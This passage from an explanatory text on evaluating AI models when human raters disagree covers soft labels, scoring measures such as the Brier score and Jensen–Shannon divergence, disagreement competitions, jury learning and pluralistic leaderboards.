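The model's estimate can also differ from the majority vote on an email. If an email happens to go to one rater from the larger group and two from the smaller, and the groups disagree, the majority vote gives the two raters' label. In the model, the one rater's answer favors their label by 49 to 1, while the two raters' answers together favor the other label by 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. The one rater's label therefore has a probability of about 84%. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could obscure genuine minority views.

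The most direct check is whether the raters' supposed mistakes coincide. If two raters are each wrong on a quarter of the emails and err independently, they should both be wrong on about 6%. If they share the same standard, they will both be counted as "wrong" on nearly 25%, which would contradict the model's central assumption that raters err independently. This check requires only the votes. It has the same purpose as looking for a second factor in the test for a shared answer key, but it shows which raters and items are involved.

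Another check is to remove some raters from the larger group and run the model again. With two of the four removed, the three friendly-minded raters outnumber the remaining two, and the model should now rate those three as the accurate ones. If the reliable and unreliable raters switch places, their estimated reliability depends on the size of their group.

Shared mistakes could also produce both patterns, for example if three raters all overlook wrong dates. But if the smaller group catches planted errors as often as the larger one, carelessness probably doesn't explain why it disagrees on other emails. Reading the disputed emails and asking the raters for their reasons also helps, since they should mention friendliness repeatedly if that is what divides them.

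An organiser with at least three raters in each camp can fit the model to each camp separately. If the smaller camp's estimated error rates fall from 25% to around 2%, and the separate models predict new votes better, two standards describe the panel better than one.

One ConvAbuse rater would be worth checking in this way. Bonagiri and colleagues estimate that the eight annotators' accuracy ranges from 52% to 80%. The least accurate annotator also has by far the highest score for strictness, which in this dataset seems to mean reporting less abuse than the model infers. That person may have rushed the task or may have had a narrower idea of what counts as abuse, and the accuracy estimate doesn't distinguish between the two.

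## How can a benchmark be scored without assuming one correct label?

When raters apply two different standards, the organiser can use the distribution of their votes as the target instead of a single correct label. If 60% of raters prefer the firm boiler email and 40% prefer the friendly one, the soft label for that item is 60–40. An AI judge scores well if it predicts that split and badly if it predicts that all raters prefer the firm email.

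### Scoring a prediction against a split vote

The simplest measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Applied to soft labels, it is

Brier score = sum over options of (predicted share − raters' share)²

A judge that gives the firm email a probability of 1 scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. A judge that predicts the 60–40 split scores 0, the best possible score. Both judges have the same accuracy because both picked the majority option.

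Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's shares, m, account for the raters' shares, h:

KL(h, m) = sum over options of h × log₂(h / m)

It is infinite if the model gives no chance at all to an option that some rater chose. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both sets of shares with their midpoint:

JS = ½ × KL(raters, midpoint) + ½ × KL(model, midpoint)

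With these logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. Here are five predictions for the 60–40 item:

| Prediction (firm–friendly) | Picks the majority option | Brier | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | Yes | 0.32 | Infinite | 0.24 |
| 99–1 | Yes | 0.30 | 1.70 | 0.21 |
| 60–40 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45–55 | No | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0–100 | No | 0.72 | Infinite | 0.40 |

The 45–55 prediction has the wrong winner, but it is much closer to the raters' votes than the prediction that gives the right winner a 100% probability.

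These measures suit models that judge or classify. A model that writes the emails can be scored in an equivalent way, by its share of the votes on each prompt instead of a win or a loss. Suppose two models each compete against the same reference model on 100 prompts. The first gets 60% of the votes on every prompt. The second gets 95% on 70 prompts and 30% on the other 30. The first model leads by 100 wins to 70 if the majority label decides each prompt, but the second leads by 75.5% to 60% on average share of votes.

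### Human label variation

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the single correct label in their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie". They listed seven myths about annotation, including the beliefs that each item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. In 2022 Barbara Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation", a term many researchers now use for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to mistakes.

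Researchers have tested the idea in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The first, in 2021, mixed language and image tasks, and the second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. They predicted the soft label for each item in one half of the competition and the label each rater gave in the other.

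For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If every rater gives an essay 4 out of 5, a prediction of 5 is one point away and a prediction of 1 is three points away, whereas the Brier score would penalise both equally.

The score for irony was the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted and actual shares of each label. The best system averaged 0.42, so its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that predicted the same typical split for every item was off by about 26 points.

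That result may be better than it looks, because only about five people labelled each item. If 30% of all potential raters would call a reply ironic, the share in a random group of five differs from 30% by 17 points on average. A system that correctly predicted 30% for such items would therefore still appear to be off by 17 points on average.

EXIST, a competition on recognising sexism in social media, used the same approach in 2026 and added brain-activity, heart-rate and eye-tracking data. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) explains that the target in the soft-label track is the distribution of the raters' labels. On one task, the top entry on EXIST's leaderboard scored 0.594, on a scale where the raters' distributions score 1. On a harder task, guessing what the maker of a meme intended, *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) reports that its system scored 0.323 and came 40th, while giving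 every meme the same overall distribution scored 0.284.

The choice of measure also affects which system ranks first. The EXIST leaderboard lists cross-entropy as well, which ranks systems in the same order as KL divergence, and the top entry had the worst cross-entropy of the leading four. Learning With Disagreements used cross-entropy in earlier years but dropped it in 2025, after a study by several of its organisers and their colleagues found that it could give counterintuitive results.

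### When people disagree, a judge can look human

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show how disagreement among human labelers can make an AI judge look better than it is under the usual agreement statistics. One test used about 10,000 pairs of sentences, each with five human labels for whether the second sentence followed from the first. They measured how much the people agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, and compared this with the agreement between the people's majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label over repeated runs.

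| Items | Share of items | Among people | Claude's majority and people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

As with the chest X-rays, the AI does better than people on contested items and worse on clear ones, so overall it seems to match them. Elangovan and colleagues point out that even random labels can look good on contested items, because if two people have given different labels, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

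The comparison exaggerates the contrast, though. The people's score is 1.00 by construction, because these are the items they agreed on. The last column also compares two majorities, while the column before it compares individuals, and pooling votes usually raises agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no gold label for each item. Because three human labels are too few to show an item's true spread, the researchers group items by their median or most common human label. They then pool the human labels in each group and compare them with the pooled AI labels using JS divergence. The final score is the average divergence across groups, weighted by group size.

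The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. On 38 comparisons between answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 as judge matched the human majority 61% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 50%. But GPT-4 favoured its own answers in 74% of the comparisons, whereas the human majority favoured them in 53% and Claude in 45%. Claude had the better (lower) JS score, 0.13 against GPT-4's 0.18. Both results are uncertain because there were so few comparisons.

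Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose everyone prefers the firm email on one item, and 60% prefer it on another. A judge that predicts 60% for the first and 100% for the second is wrong about both, but the pooled shares match.

### More items or more raters?

If five raters are too few to show how opinions on an item truly split, an organiser could hire more raters for each item and use fewer items. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reported that benchmarks need at least ten raters per item, not the usual three to five. It covers the study *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025).

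The researchers simulated a human panel and two models, based on real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other qualities. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as the panel's, while model B's contained some added noise. A good benchmark should therefore put A ahead. The researchers fixed the total number of ratings and varied how they divided them between items and raters. For the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, A came out ahead this often:

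| Raters per item | Items | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy means matching the panel's most common answer, and total variation is again the Manhattan distance. The simulation takes as many answers from each model as from the panel. With many answers per item, the noise in model B's answers averages out and its most common answer is usually the same as model A's, so accuracy can't distinguish the models. Total variation still can, because B's answers are spread differently.

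Korn and Welty recommend using many items with few raters to measure accuracy, and fewer items with more raters to capture the range of opinion (*Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026). They say reliable results often take more than ten raters per item, but about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the organiser divides them well.

In the table, ten raters per item did worse than one, even on total variation. Some of the best splits also leave almost no items. When model B had a more obvious defect, the smallest toxicity budget that gave a statistically significant result on total variation was 1,000 ratings, and the clearest result came from 120 raters per item, which leaves about eight comments. Eight items can be enough in a simulation where the same kind of noise affects every item, but they would be a poor test of a real model, which may be good at apologies and bad at complaints.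 Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their advice on newly collected data.

They also didn't simulate models that state probabilities, and for those the choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose an organiser collects one vote per item, and every item would divide the population 60–40. Measured by total variation, where lower is better, a model that is always certain of the majority option averages 0.80 and one that correctly predicts 60–40 averages 0.96, so the overconfident model scores better. With three votes per item, the accurate model scores better, averaging 0.46 against 0.80. Under the Brier score, the accurate model has the better average with any number of votes. With one vote, the averages are 0.48 and 0.80, and the gap stays at 0.32 however many votes are collected. An organiser who uses the Brier score can compare such models with one vote on each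 of many items, but can't tell from those votes which items are contested.

Other results fit the view that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on what the organiser measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But two ratings per document are too few to show much about the spread of ratings.

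The original simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one strict rater may label many comments, and those labels are not independent evidence. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept track of which raters had labelled which batch of toxic comments. The required budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for a version of JS. On the chatbot safety data, when model B's defect was small, accuracy couldn't detect it even with 50,000 ratings.

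### Naming whose judgement counts

A soft label records how many raters chose each option but not who they were. In the half of the 2025 competition that involved individual raters, the best systems on the overall leaderboard gave a language model examples of a rater's earlier labels and asked it to predict the next one. The winning team found that these examples helped a lot, while information such as age and gender added almost nothing. Another team, which used a smaller model, got better predictions when it included raters' nationality and ethnicity.

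Individual raters' labels were still hard to predict. On irony, with 506 raters, the winning system got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. On the sentence pairs, with only four raters, the best system cut the error from 34.5% to 12.4%, but it used the raters' written explanations, which can reveal the label. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) suggests that individual views can be hard to learn when a task is complex. Its raters named the unstated link between two pieces of text, and gave an average of 6.3 different labels per item at the finest level of detail. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every rater in their test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well systems would predict the labels of new raters.

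If a model can predict how individual raters would vote, an organiser can choose the panel after the ratings are collected. Gordon and colleagues proposed this method, called jury learning, in 2022. The organiser specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six professional writers and six general readers. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would vote, and repeats this with many juries to reach a typical verdict. Juries designed by practitioners changed 14% of the classifications.

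The make-up of the jury can decide the result. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, writers chose the prompted AI's excerpt 27% of the time and general readers 57%. A jury of 12 general readers would tend to favour the AI, but a jury with six of each would give it only 42% of the votes on average. Jury learning requires the organiser to specify a jury, but doesn't determine which jury is right. The system also predicts the jurors' votes, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are.

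A simpler approach is to publish a separate score for each group. Suppose one assistant satisfies 80% of a company's younger users and 50% of its older ones, while another satisfies 70% of both. If four-fifths of the users are young, the first has the higher average, 74% against 70%, and only the separate scores show that it satisfies fewer of the older users. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and people of the same age can want very different things.

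### A leaderboard with room for minorities

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose a single ranking that represents large groups of users without anyone having to define those groups. In their example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking as the majority. If users try only the top three, those in the minority get the three models they like least, while those in the majority find their favourite.

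The same win rates could come from a population in which each person's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley–Terry can't distinguish the two populations, because it uses only the overall results for each pair of models.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore adapt a condition from the theory of elections, called local stability. The top k models on a leaderboard are stable if, for every model x outside the top k,

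share of users who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1 / k

In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. That is more than one third, so the top three are unstable. Moving f up to third place solves the problem, because everyone's favourite is then in the top three. A stable leaderboard has to meet the condition for every value of k.

The method starts with models that represent many users well, sets those users aside, and looks for models that suit the rest. It needs several comparisons from each user, and that number grows roughly in proportion to k. In the worst case, it guarantees only that no more than about 16/k of users prefer an excluded model, which rules nothing out unless k is above 16. For a full ranking, the bound is about 64/k.

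It did much better in simulations, which used 20 leading models from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, and artificial users whose tastes clustered around 20 kinds of prompt. When users within each cluster were alike, the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable at the top four and top five. With more variety within clusters, it was unstable only at the top five, and with a lot of variety it was stable at both. The new rankings were stable throughout. But real people ask about both code and recipes, so the simulations don't show that the actual leaderboard neglects a particular group of people.

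The method also has to choose which models each user compares as the votes come in, so it can't re-rank old data. Rank means something different on such a leaderboard, since model f would be third although 60% of users like it least. The ranking is therefore useful to someone who will try several models but misleading to someone who wants the third-best one.

### Objections to using the spread

The spread of votes depends on who was hired to label the data. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four datasets in which different people had labelled the same 15 sentence pairs. The distributions were identical in only 2.2% of the comparisons between datasets, and the possible labels were in the same order in 43.3%.

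The first figure is less damaging than it looks, because one dataset had four raters and another had five, and a split of four votes can't exactly match a split of five unless everyone agrees. The second figure is more worrying, although small panels also produce accidental ties and reversals. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing rankings of the options as well as their shares. Rankings are more stable, but they treat a 51–49 split like a 99–1 split. Chen and colleagues also object to forcing the shares to add up to 100%, since a rater may find several options reasonable.

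A majority label also depends on which raters were hired, and it makes that dependence harder to see. Organisers who keep the individual votes can describe the raters, show how the results change with another pool, or weight the votes to match the intended users, though they still have to decide who those users are.

Another objection is that a soft label preserves careless errors. If everyone would call an answer helpful but one rater in ten picks one of the two labels at random, the soft label becomes 95–5. A model that predicts 95–5 then scores better than one that correctly predicts 100–0. The difference is only 0.005 under the Brier score, but under KL divergence the 100–0 prediction receives an infinite penalty. The 2025 competition had a version of this problem because it used the first round of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labels, including those that the annotators later withdrew.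 Organisers can remove withdrawn labels or apply Gordon and colleagues' correction for slips before they calculate the shares, but deleting every unpopular label would bring back the majority vote.

The most practical objection is that a developer has to ship one model, and a distribution of labels may not settle which one. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model to recognise irony in two ways. The version trained on majority labels matched the majority label 79.1% of the time, and the version trained on soft labels did so 74.4% of the time. But the soft-label version's predictions were closer to the spread of raters' answers, with an average JS divergence of 0.134, compared with 0.655 for the majority-label version. The size of that gap is hard to believe, because with two options, a model that picks the majority label 79% of the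 time can't average more than about 0.46. If the soft-label version is still the closer of the two, which version is better depends on the job. A filter that must label each post needs the majority-label version, while a tool that sends contested posts to a human moderator may work better with the soft-label version.

Elangovan and colleagues accept that one label per item may be enough when people overwhelmingly prefer one model. They suggest that when the votes are close, the outputs may be similar, in which case a developer can choose on price. But a 50–50 vote could also mean that half the users strongly prefer one model and half strongly prefer the other, and then it may be worth offering both. Raters can help distinguish these cases by recording how strongly they prefer an answer.

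A developer that can release only one model needs a rule for weighing one group's satisfaction against another's. Of the two assistants above, a developer that wants the highest average satisfaction would release the first, and one that wants to satisfy at least 60% of every age group would release the second.
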